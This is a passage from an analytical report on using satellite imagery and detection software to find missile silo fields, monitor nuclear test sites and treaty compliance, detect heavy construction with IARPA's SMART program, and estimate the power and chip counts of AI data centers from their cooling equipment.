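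Eveleth used Planet's 3 m images, which cover the area almost daily. A very sharp commercial image covers only about 78 km², so covering the 1,800 km² that Lewis and Eveleth gave for the field would have taken at least 23 of them. They concluded that nobody could have found and described the field without frequent, wide images like Planet's. However, free Sentinel-2 images might have been enough to notice it. Shephard Media's *What's the reason behind China's ICBM silo building spree?* gives the domes' width as about 70 m, so each would cover about 38 pixels, which is enough to notice a grid of pale dots but probably not to identify them.

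*The Washington Post* reported the discovery of the Yumen field on June 30, 2021. On July 26, the Federation reported a second field near Hami, 380 km northwest of Yumen, which Korda had spotted in commercial images. In *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, the Federation described domes over at least 14 silos and soil cleared for another 19. It estimated from the outline of the grid that the field would have about 110 silos, again about 3 km apart. On August 12, a US Air Force research institute made public a third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

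Neither Lewis and Eveleth nor the Federation explained why they looked at those stretches of desert. Korda wrote in a later essay only that researchers used the domes to identify the fields. The accounts do show that each find made the next easier. The video led researchers to Jilantai, where they learned what the domes covered, and from Yumen they learned how China laid out a full field of domes.

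Some people suggested that the sites were wind turbines rather than silos. Kristensen and Korda (2021) answered that the images, together with apparent confirmations by US officials, pointed to hundreds of silos. A radar image of a dome at Yumen, taken by Capella Space in July 2021, showed the frame of an airlock and signs of activity in the center, where the shaft would be. The Federation described this image in *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* but could make out little else beneath the dome.

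Counting silos also doesn't show how many missiles they will hold. The Federation estimated that China's ICBMs carried about 185 warheads in 2021. Filling every new silo would raise that to 415 with one warhead per missile, or to more than 875 with three. Lewis thought China would probably build more silos than missiles and move the missiles around, so that an attacker would have to target every silo.

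### Whether software could have found them first

Construction at Yumen began in March 2020, about 15 months before the disclosure, although most of it took place after February 2021. Hami had been visible for less than five months. Lewis and Eveleth at first told people that work at Yumen began after February 2021, and only on closer examination found that they had missed the earlier construction. Software that compared every image with the previous one might have detected that earlier work.

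No public detector flagged the fields, probably because nobody outside government was running one for silos. The best-tested detector for Chinese missile sites, by Cannaday and colleagues, was built to find surface-to-air batteries. Finished silos in other countries would have been poor training examples because the new Chinese silos were still pits under domes. Before Yumen, the only similar examples publicly known were the dozen or so at Jilantai.

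A detector trained on those few domes could still have worked, because the grid provides a second test. Suppose that it raised one false alarm per 100 km², or 10,000 over a million square kilometers of desert. In a square grid with 3 km spacing, most silos have three or four neighbors at that distance. The ring between 2.7 and 3.3 km from any alarm has an area of

π × (3.3² − 2.7²) ≈ 11.3 km²,

so on average it would contain 0.113 false alarms. If false alarms were scattered at random, the chance of three or more in the ring would be about 1 in 4,500. Discarding every alarm with fewer than three such neighbors would therefore leave about two of the 10,000, while keeping most of a completed silo field.

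Real false alarms would be harder to filter out by spacing, since wind turbines and oil wells also stand in regular patterns. The rule also requires developers to know the spacing, which became clear only with Yumen. And a dome detector can't find silos before their domes go up. At Hami it would have had 14 domes to find in late July and fewer in the spring, when most of the site was bare or cleared ground. Some shelters there were long rectangles, which a network trained on round domes might have missed.

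No published study appears to have run a detector on the silo fields since then, so there are no figures for recall or false alarms. As with Natanz, developers could test a network on old images. They could train it on Jilantai alone, then scan northern China month by month from March 2020.

Little is public about what governments' own systems found. Intelligence agencies rarely announce what they see, so the title of a 2021 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program*, is known to be true only of the public disclosure. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, think the US government probably already knew of many of the silo complexes. US Strategic Command confirmed the finds quickly, which fits that view but doesn't show whether software or people had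 spotted them. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a think tank report that urges faster adoption of AI, US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on people to interpret images.

### Reading construction at Lop Nur

Unlike the silo fields, China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur is in a publicly known location. Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, studied it and other test sites for the Open Nuclear Network, a research group in Vienna. They found maintenance and possible expansion at Lop Nur, and maintenance and modernization at the American site in Nevada.

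It is unclear whether software did any of this work. The hard part was interpreting the construction. The Open Nuclear Network judged it nearly impossible to tell from images alone whether an experiment in a tunnel uses only conventional explosives or includes a small nuclear explosion. A change detector could mark a new road or tunnel entrance at Lop Nur, as it could in Nevada, but that would not show which kind of experiment the construction was for.

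Renny Babiarz, a former US government analyst, compared recent and older images of Lop Nur to trace how the site developed. He identified a new test area of roughly 26 km² with deep boreholes, power lines and a substation, according to a *New York Times* article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Boreholes are stronger evidence than new buildings because underground tests are often conducted in vertical shafts. They indicate preparation but do not prove that a test has taken place.

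That distinction became important in 2026, when the United States accused China of secret low-yield tests. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* recounts the American claim that China used "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Such a test could leave few surface traces for a person or a program to find.

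### Monitoring nuclear forces after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Within hours of the expiry, Trump called for a new treaty, but his spokesperson knew of no agreement to keep the old limits in the meantime, and China declined to join disarmament talks (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This statement of intent does not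 limit weapons.

Morić and Korda had published a plan for this situation three months before the treaty ended. Under the plan, the United States and Russia would keep to the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data, but satellites would replace the inspectors. Each side would also have to make its weapons visible from above, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

| Weapon | What the host would do | What the other side would check |
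|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos and submarines | Open doors or hatches at a time the other side picks; announce loading in advance | Whether a missile is inside; cranes and loading vehicles |
| Bombers | Paint a code on the wings or body, readable from orbit | Number, type and location |
| Truck-mounted missiles | Mark the launchers and show them while at base | Number at each base |
| Warheads on a missile | Take off the missile's nose cover | Number of reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads |
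| Warheads in storage | Block bunker gates with concrete; lay chains or sand across the roads | Signs that heavy vehicles have come or gone |

#### What the software would do

At air bases, software would detect, classify and count nuclear bombers in radar images. A high-resolution optical satellite would photograph the codes painted on the aircraft when the sky cleared. This is far easier than searching a desert for silos, because the parties declare where the aircraft are and the software examines only a few dozen places. But the count has to be more exact. A 5% error in a fleet of 60 bombers is three aircraft, so people would still have to check the result.

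At storage sites, software would look for disturbed ground by comparing the phase of radar echoes, which depends on the distance between the satellite and the surface. If s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from the same pixel on two dates, written as complex numbers that hold both strength and phase, their coherence over a small patch is

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²),

where the star means that the phase is reversed. Undisturbed ground gives a value near 1. A truck that shifts the sand or the chains lowers it, even if the truck has left before the second image. Compacted sand suits this method because it stays coherent when nothing touches it. The IAEA already uses similar radar series to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities, according to Morić and Korda.

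Using such software in a treaty would take more than a working algorithm. Allison and Herzog (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that verification agencies may leave promising algorithms unused for years because of validation rules, commercial secrecy and concerns about sovereignty.

#### Objections to replacing inspectors

Commercial images may not be sharp enough to show whether a silo is loaded. In a 30 cm image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals. They say that government satellites reach 10 cm or better, and that the country with the silos could help by lighting them, painting the missile covers or placing radar reflectors in empty silos. Their plan is attractive partly because a country could use commercial images to prove a violation publicly without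 revealing what its spy satellites can see. Proving that a silo is loaded this way would require sharper commercial cameras.

A host could also load missiles between satellite passes, since orbits are predictable. But loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that should capture the vehicles during loading. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone could do this.

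No satellite can tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape. Counting the cones would still set an upper limit on the number of warheads, and a host would gain little by passing off decoys as warheads. Morić and Korda also consider the risk of spying by third countries small, because the viewing window would be short and its timing secret, and because nuclear states have themselves published closer pictures of their warheads.

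Hidden weapons are the most serious gap. Morić and Korda concede that satellites would probably miss the movement of a few warheads. They argue that a larger stockpile would need guarded bunkers, and that commercial satellites have proven effective at finding unknown nuclear sites. The Chinese silo fields only partly support the claim about satellites. They were large domes in open desert, yet Yumen went unreported for 15 months. A few bunkers on an existing army base would be much harder to spot.

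There is some evidence that large violations would be detected. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda read this as a success for remote monitoring. The department may also have used intercepted communications and human sources, so its assessment is weaker evidence that satellites alone would be enough.

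The plan removes inspectors, which were Russia's main objection, but both militaries would still have to agree to open silos on request. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites has also lapsed, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned, so the parties would first need to restore it. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could instead make a commitment on its own, without negotiation, publish how others can check it, and let anyone with commercial or public satellite images do so. This would suit a promise not to build new silo fields, since a breach can be visible even in images at 3 m resolution.

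## Detecting heavy construction across whole regions

The silo field at Yumen and the tunnel complex at Behjatabad both went unreported for months, although satellites had photographed the work. A detector for ordinary building sites has many more examples to learn from than one for silos or centrifuge plants. AIwire's *IARPA Launches Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique Program* (2021) reported that the intelligence research agency IARPA announced SMART, a program to find large construction projects automatically, on January 6, 2021.

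According to Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview*, five teams competed to search areas of around 1,000 km² over about eight years of images. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) points out that the teams' software received only the outline of a region and a time frame, and had to select its own images. The software then had to outline every large building project and date its stages.

### What counts as heavy construction

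In *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues count a site only if it covers more than 8,000 m², about nine Landsat pixels or 80 Sentinel-2 pixels. This area includes all the land disturbed by the work, not just the building.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Factories, power plants, warehouses, ports | Solar fields |
| Malls, hospitals, office buildings, stadiums | Sports fields, golf courses and parking lots on their own |
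| Apartment buildings and row houses | Detached single-family homes, even whole neighborhoods |
| Schools, parking garages, electrical substations | Roads, bridges and tunnels on their own |

A nuclear reactor would count as a power plant. Data centers aren't on the list, but a large one would presumably count as an industrial or commercial building.

Cleared land counts only if someone later builds on it, so an observer often can't tell whether a site qualifies while it is being cleared. In an article carried by Space Today, Jack Cooper, who managed the program, gave a similar reason for not sending an alert whenever green ground turns brown, which is that the cause might be logging. Detecting dump trucks wouldn't be enough either, because they also drive on highways and park in driveways.

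The program divides a project into stages. Site preparation covers clearing and shaping the ground. Active construction starts with the foundations, and post-construction starts when the work looks finished. Goldberg and colleagues had planned to use finer stages but dropped them because people couldn't reliably tell them apart in the available images.

### The labeled sites and the images

To train and test the software, labelers had to find thousands of building sites by hand. Many countries have databases of construction projects, but these were often incomplete or unreliable, so the labelers searched old images in Google Earth.

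The more carefully labeled collection covers 25 regions around the world, totaling over 4,600 km², from January 2014 to August 2021. It contains 1,174 construction sites with dated stages, 214 without stages, and 516 examples of large changes that don't count as heavy construction. The density of sites varies widely, and one region near Dubai has more than 250 in about 400 km². The program kept eight of the 25 regions secret for testing.

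A second, much larger collection has more than 28,500 sites in 84 regions covering 183,000 km², but it gives only start and end dates and is somewhat less accurate. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab's *IARPA SMART Public Dataset* makes the program's labels available to anyone.

| Satellites | Pixel size | Usual time between images | Labeled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | 15 days | 12,916 |
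| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days | 25,473 |
| WorldView-1, -2 and -3 (commercial) | 0.3–0.5 m in black and white | 1–6 months | 19,971 |
| Planet (commercial) | 3–5 m | 1 day | None |

Each observation in this table is one site on one day. The median site has 35 observations, spread over a project that lasts about two years on average. To check the labels, two groups independently labeled the same 50 sites. On average, they agreed substantially on both outlines and stages.

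### How the program scores the software

For finding sites, the main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 counts detections without regard to their size, so software that draws one huge outline around a real site could score as well as software that traces it closely. Goldberg and colleagues therefore added a second measure:

false-alarm area = area of false detections / area of the region without construction.

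The measures of dating accuracy are an F1 score for each construction stage and the average number of days between the stage's true and estimated start. Another test checks whether software can predict when an unfinished project will end.

### How GeoWATCH finds and dates a site

The software company Kitware led one of the teams and released its system, GeoWATCH, as open source. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system searches images with 10 m pixels, then checks each candidate in images with 2 m pixels.

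GeoWATCH first looks up the Landsat, Sentinel-2 and WorldView images of a region. For each image, it stores the transformation that aligns the image to a common grid, so it can cut the same patch of ground out of every image. It then merges each satellite's images from one year into a single image by taking the median value of every pixel. The median removes clouds if they cover a spot in fewer than half of the images, but it can also remove anything else that lasts only a few months, including a short period of site preparation.

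A neural network processes these yearly images in sequence, using the red, green, blue and near-infrared bands plus 36 numbers per pixel from COLD, an older algorithm for tracking disturbed land. The network gives each pixel p in each image t a score S(p,t) for how likely it is that construction is under way there. It processes the region in overlapping windows, and the software averages the results where they overlap.

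To turn pixels into sites, GeoWATCH takes each pixel's highest score over the whole period,

M(p) = maximum of S(p,t) over all t,

and keeps the pixels where M(p) is above 0.375. Neighboring pixels form one candidate site. The software discards candidates smaller than 7,200 m² or larger than 8 km². The upper limit could matter for the largest projects, because a nuclear complex or a data center campus that covers more than 8 km² might disappear from the results. A user looking for such sites would have to raise it.

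GeoWATCH then averages the scores inside each outline for each year and drops the years below 0.3. For example, if a candidate scores 0.05 in 2016, 0.10 in 2017, 0.55 in 2018, 0.70 in 2019 and 0.20 in 2020, the software would date the construction to 2018 and 2019.

For the closer check, the software fetches all available WorldView images of the candidate and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month. A network scores every pixel again, for construction in general and for each stage. Starting from the highest-scoring spots, the software divides the rough outline into smaller, more exact ones. It rejects a candidate if no spot scores at least 0.3.

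Finally, GeoWATCH assigns a stage to the site in each image, or "no activity" if no stage scores above 0.3. The first image labeled as site preparation sets the start date, and the last one labeled as active construction sets the end date. The dates therefore can't be more precise than the gaps between usable images allow. A single mislabeled image can also make a date wrong. If the network labeled a roof repair as active construction three years after a building was finished, the end date would be three years too late.

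McVicar and colleagues, at the satellite company BlackSky, built a different system for the same program. It also uses Planet images and processes ten images of a place at a time. One network picks out features in each image separately, and another compares those features over time. The paper gives no scores, but it shows examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, where the software outlined sites from land clearing onward.

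### How well the software finds sites

Kitware and its partners published scores for a version that uses only free images. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) tested three networks on 17 regions.

| Network | Average F1 | Average false-alarm area |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images alone | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| Trained on the images plus features that other networks had extracted from them | 36.0% | 2.5% |
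| Retrained many times as new data and labels arrived | 43.1% | 2.5% |

A system that found 43 of 100 sites and raised 57 false alarms, for example, would have an F1 of 43%. The average could be too favorable because the program released these 17 regions for training and validation. However, the best network scored slightly higher, 48%, on the data that Greenwell and colleagues had set aside for testing.

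F1 scores for single regions ranged from 0% in Peru, where the network found no sites, to 71% in Bahrain. Bahrain also had the largest false-alarm area, at 11.5%. F1 tends to be higher where building sites are common, for the same reason that precision was low for missile batteries, which are rare. A search of thinly populated land would probably have a lower F1 even if the network made no more mistakes per square kilometer.

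The average false-alarm area of 2.5% is large for a search of a whole country. Over 100,000 km², people would have to check 2,500 km² of land. In the search for Chinese missile batteries, all the candidates covered only about 0.15% of the region. But SMART's regions are mostly city-sized and full of other changes, so the rate might be much lower in a desert.

Greenwell and colleagues also tried leaving out each satellite's images in turn. With images from both satellites and no extra features, the best network scored 43.2% on the test data. It scored 37.6% with Landsat alone and 34.0% with Sentinel-2 alone, even though Sentinel-2 has sharper images. Sentinel-2 probably scored lower because the test period starts in 2014 and the collection has hardly any Sentinel-2 images from before 2017. Sentinel-2 alone might do better in a search today than this result suggests.

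GeoWATCH takes a second look using commercial images at 2 m resolution, which should remove some false alarms. Crall and colleagues report that the team's F1 score for finding sites rose over 18 months of retraining, including in the secret test regions, but they don't say how much the sharper images contributed.

Much less is known about how well the software dates the stages. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that classifying stages and predicting completion were both difficult in preliminary results. The papers from Kitware and BlackSky give no average error in days for any stage.

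#### Looking back and looking ahead

Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what is being built now. The published scores are for an easier task. Greenwell's network compared 11 images spread over the three years before and the three years after a given date, so the later images often showed the finished building. Someone who wants early warning has only the images up to today, and the newest may show only bare soil.

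Goldberg and colleagues wrote that a next step was to process new images as they arrive, which they said was closer to how analysts would use the software. Early alarms will be less reliable, because some cleared land will become a golf course or a solar field. An analyst can wait a few months for foundations to appear and get a more reliable alarm, or learn of the project sooner but check more false alarms.

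### Measuring the growth of Chinese industrial sites

Brewer, Lv and Runfola (2023), at William & Mary in Virginia, tried to measure how much ground the structures at 419 known sites covered over time, rather than search for new sites. Their paper, *Tracking the industrial growth of modern China with high-resolution panchromatic imagery*, covers 215 factories, 148 power stations and 56 ports. They used 2,078 images from 2002 to 2021, nearly all black and white. Each image showed a square 800 m on a side, with pixels of about 50 cm.

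The group first trained Mask R-CNN, a network that detects each object and outlines it. It learned from 4,582 images of buildings in Shanghai and then from images of industrial sites in which people had outlined every structure. On 37 images kept out of training, only 30% of the structures it marked overlapped a real one by at least a tenth, and 11% did so by at least half.

The network often mistook fields, forests and ponds for industrial structures. Brewer and colleagues blame the lack of color in the images, since color would separate a blue pond from a gray roof. This is plausible, but they didn't train a color version for comparison. In the missile search, removing color lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so having only 182 hand-outlined industrial images may have mattered more. The researchers also couldn't separate industrial buildings from shops and homes, because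 the people outlining them often couldn't tell which was which and so marked every structure.

Mask R-CNN's measurements then served as training labels for another network, which took all images of a site in order as input and estimated the total built area in each. Its average error was about 21,000 m², slightly more than a hall 200 m long and 100 m wide. This error was measured against Mask R-CNN's measurements rather than the real area, so it leaves out Mask R-CNN's mistakes.

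Even by this measure the result is weak. Mask R-CNN's areas had a standard deviation of 27,753 m². If they were roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average would give an error of about

0.8 × 27,753 ≈ 22,000 m²,

nearly the same as the network's. The average growth it estimated between the oldest and newest image of a site was 4,084 m², about a fifth of its error. Some errors may cancel out when the same site appears in both images. But the network also estimated that every one of the 419 sites had grown, which is hard to believe of two decades of Chinese industry.

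Brewer and colleagues put more weight on the overall trend. In the hand-outlined images, the average built area fell by 22.5% from 2018 to 2021. Their method was the only automatic one that showed any decline, and it showed a drop of just 0.6%. Each site appears only once in this comparison, with nine sites in 2018 and 94 in 2021, so the apparent decline may reflect which sites had images in which year. Brewer and colleagues mention the small sample as a possible explanation.

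The group also tried to estimate a site's size from its brightness at night. Brightness explained only 10% of the variation in built area, because each pixel in the night-light images is about 500 m across and mixes a factory's light with that of its neighbors.

### From building sites to nuclear plants and data centers

A construction detector can be trained without images of enrichment plants, so it avoids the shortage of examples that limits detectors for nuclear plants. Machines usually clear and level the ground before a large plant of any kind goes up, and this looks much the same whether the building will hold centrifuges, computers or furniture. SMART's two collections provide tens of thousands of examples.

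Cleared ground is also visible in free Sentinel-2 images, where a square kilometer of bare soil covers 10,000 pixels. The satellites take a new image every five to ten days, or roughly 70 to 150 over a two-year project. Clouds will spoil many of these, but a search needs only a few clear ones. Clearing a whole site is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall, which can be built with an ordinary roof.

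Some projects would still go undetected. Moving equipment into an existing factory disturbs no ground. SMART's rules also exclude roads and tunnels on their own, so a network trained on its labels might have learned to ignore the tunnel work at Behjatabad. When Greenwell and colleagues ran their network without further training on another public test, which also counts changes to roads and large earthworks, its F1 was only 8%. They attribute this mainly to the kinds of change it had not learned to detect.

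#### Something large, but of unknown purpose

A construction detector indicates that somebody is building something large, but an analyst still has to find out what it is. Suppose that software detected all 28,500 sites in SMART's larger collection with no false alarms, and that one of them was a secret enrichment plant. At ten minutes per site, checking them all would take 4,750 hours. The building detector for declared nuclear sites leaves analysts with the same problem on a smaller scale, though they already know that each site is nuclear.

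An analyst could shorten the list of detected construction sites by removing small ones, since a large AI data center needs far more land than a school or a grocery store. That would work less well for finding a centrifuge plant, which can be small. It is also hard to tell what a site is for when it is still bare ground. Cooling equipment or a reactor's containment building makes the purpose much clearer, but these appear later, when there is less warning time.

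Researchers have begun to train software to identify what a building is for. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's labels into questions and answers about 21,837 Sentinel-2 images. They produced 65,511 examples about single images and about 2.3 million that compare two images of a site. They want a model that can use a series of dated images to describe what is being built and how far along it is, including, for example, that a completed building is likely a data center.

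They have built the training system but reported no final test results. The labels may also be too coarse for this purpose, because SMART's rules put factories, power plants and warehouses in one industrial category. A model would need additional labels to learn to distinguish a data center from a warehouse of the same size.

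## Estimating the power of known data centers from their cooling equipment

A finished data center is easier to recognize than one under construction because most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors. Researchers can also use that equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, relies heavily on such estimates for its public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the database's first version, which covered 13 U.S. sites, on November 4, 2025.

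The team analyzes the images manually. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how its members look through satellite images, building permits and other local records, and count the fans on the cooling equipment. A regression, a formula fitted to data, then converts the counts into megawatts. The team uses AI tools mainly to search for text, such as a permit that gives a site's exact address. The method is still relevant to automated searches because it shows what software would have to recognize and count.

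### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Epoch's staff learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. If a report names only a city or county, they may search the area by eye. After *The New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The tip made this search much easier than finding a site that nobody has announced.

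Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together separate a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

| Feature | Why a data center has it | What an analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat | Rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; the fans can look like dark holes |
| Backup generators | They supply power if the main source fails | A row of rectangular units beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks |
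| Substation | It connects the site to the electrical grid | In the United States, a gray slab with boxes and cables; in China, often a plain rectangular building with cables coming out |

Refrigerated warehouses also have cooling equipment, hospitals have backup generators, and steelworks have substations. Few other buildings are likely to have all three on this scale, but Epoch's description of the method doesn't include a count, so the rule's precision in a wide-area search is unknown.

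The analysts track land clearing and roof construction in free Sentinel-2 images. To count fans, they buy images with pixels of 30 cm or less from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus.

Cooling towers appeared late in the construction of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building was operating by April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. An image from July 2024 showed three cooling towers at the second building, which Epoch considered operational less than four months later. At the third building, the first tower fans were visible in October 2025, about eight months before the estimated start of operation. Someone who relied on cooling towers to identify these buildings would have had only a few months' warning, although the ground had been bare for years.

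### From fan counts to megawatts

The heat from the computers has to leave the building. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* describes a common design in which server fans blow out hot air, an indoor cooling unit absorbs the heat, and separate liquid circuits carry it to a chiller and a cooling tower. Chillers are large refrigeration machines, and some release the heat directly to the air through their own fans. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media that cooling is a useful clue to a site's power and that the team often has little other information about it.

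To build its regression, the team collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It found that a unit's cooling capacity depends strongly on the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, the analysts saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers, so they could use the chiller formula.

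Two more formulas lead from there to the power of the whole site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat inside the building, so the cooling system has to remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce. Dividing the cooling capacity by the cooling overhead corrects for this. Peak PUE is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Multiplying the IT power by peak PUE adds the electricity that the cooling system and other equipment use.

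Peak PUE should be slightly higher than ordinary PUE, which compares average energy use over a period, because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Epoch AI uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for companies that run very large data centers of their own, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Google reported an average ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while an industry survey found an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW.

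Suppose a building has 40 chillers, each able to remove 2.5 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. The chillers can remove 100 MW, so the IT power is about 91 MW. Total power is about 109 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 127 MW with 1.4. Choosing the wrong default PUE would therefore change the total by about 17%, but not the IT power. SemiAnalysis estimates that cooling accounts for 60 to 80% of the power used for anything other than computing, so the type of cooling matters most when choosing a peak PUE. Air cooling generally requires a higher value than evaporative cooling.

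#### A check against a permit in Omaha

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. From these numbers, the regression gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site states how much water the towers can handle, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, a unit of cooling capacity equal to 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies

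144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

which is within 1% of the estimate from the image.

This near-perfect estimate of cooling capacity supports the formula for cooling towers, but the building's IT power is much less certain. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building. Ordinary cooling overhead wouldn't account for the gap between 210.5 MW and 79 MW, and the site's entry doesn't explain it. The towers may include a large reserve, or the analysts may have given more weight to other evidence.

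### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the regression predicts. How much heat a unit can remove depends on settings its operator chooses, such as fan speed, which a satellite image doesn't show.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. For other sites, it compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as the IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values.

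That range is probably too favorable. The largest error was originally higher, and the team then tuned the model using the same reference data, so the comparison is not an independent test. Some reference values are also estimates. The team more cautiously says that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would then usually be between 71 and 140 MW, but one site in five would be outside the equivalent range.

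#### Misread and missing equipment

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the formula for towers gave 1.5 GW. They recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which release heat to the air without evaporating water.

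The size of the building revealed the mistake in this case, but a misidentification that made the estimate only 50% too high might have looked plausible. Software that counted fans would have the same problem, since even a perfect count at Fairwater would have produced 1.5 GW with the wrong formula. To be useful, an object detector would have to identify the type of cooling equipment as well as find the units.

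The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. The analysts in Mississippi could recognize such buildings because they had seen others of the same design, but they would need other evidence to estimate their power. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more computing power into each building.

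Other cooling designs could also make the method less accurate. Galaxy, an 800 MW campus under construction in Inner Mongolia, uses a single water loop for its air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers and doesn't need conventional central chillers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Some equipment will presumably remain outdoors to release the heat, but a formula fitted to chillers might give a poor estimate for whatever replaces them.

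#### Other evidence on power

American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit usually lists the number and capacity of the generators, which operators often size to carry the whole facility at its peak. The generators' capacity can therefore be used to estimate the facility's power without relying on its cooling equipment. However, some operators install much less backup power, and this is becoming more common at the largest AI sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change, whereas an image shows the equipment installed so far.

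At Abilene, the team had six estimates of one building's total power, from sources including company reports, the cooling model and the chip count. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the team judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest was 37% above the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world.

Some sites require more than one method. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio includes weatherproof tents, rented space and the company's usual buildings. According to 404 Media, the analysts used land-use maps and gas turbine permits there, along with images of the cooling equipment.

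### From megawatts to chips

Power alone doesn't show how much computing a data center can do, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The database therefore estimates which chips a site contains and how many. Where companies have disclosed the number, the team works from chips to power and regards the result as more trustworthy than the cooling estimate. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

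number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the team uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads.

It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

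H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and holds chips that draw 1,000 watts each and are twice as fast as an H100. With the combined factor of 1.74, it has room for about 57,500 chips, or 115,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips draw the same power but are only as fast as an H100, the total is 57,500 H100-equivalents, although the building looks the same from above.

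Misreading product data can have a similar effect. Nvidia usually advertises speeds for a mode that skips zeros in the calculation, which doubles the figure, so the team divides it by two. Chip names also cause confusion. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and it isn't always clear whether figures in industry reports refer to superchips or processors.

#### The objection that images don't show chips

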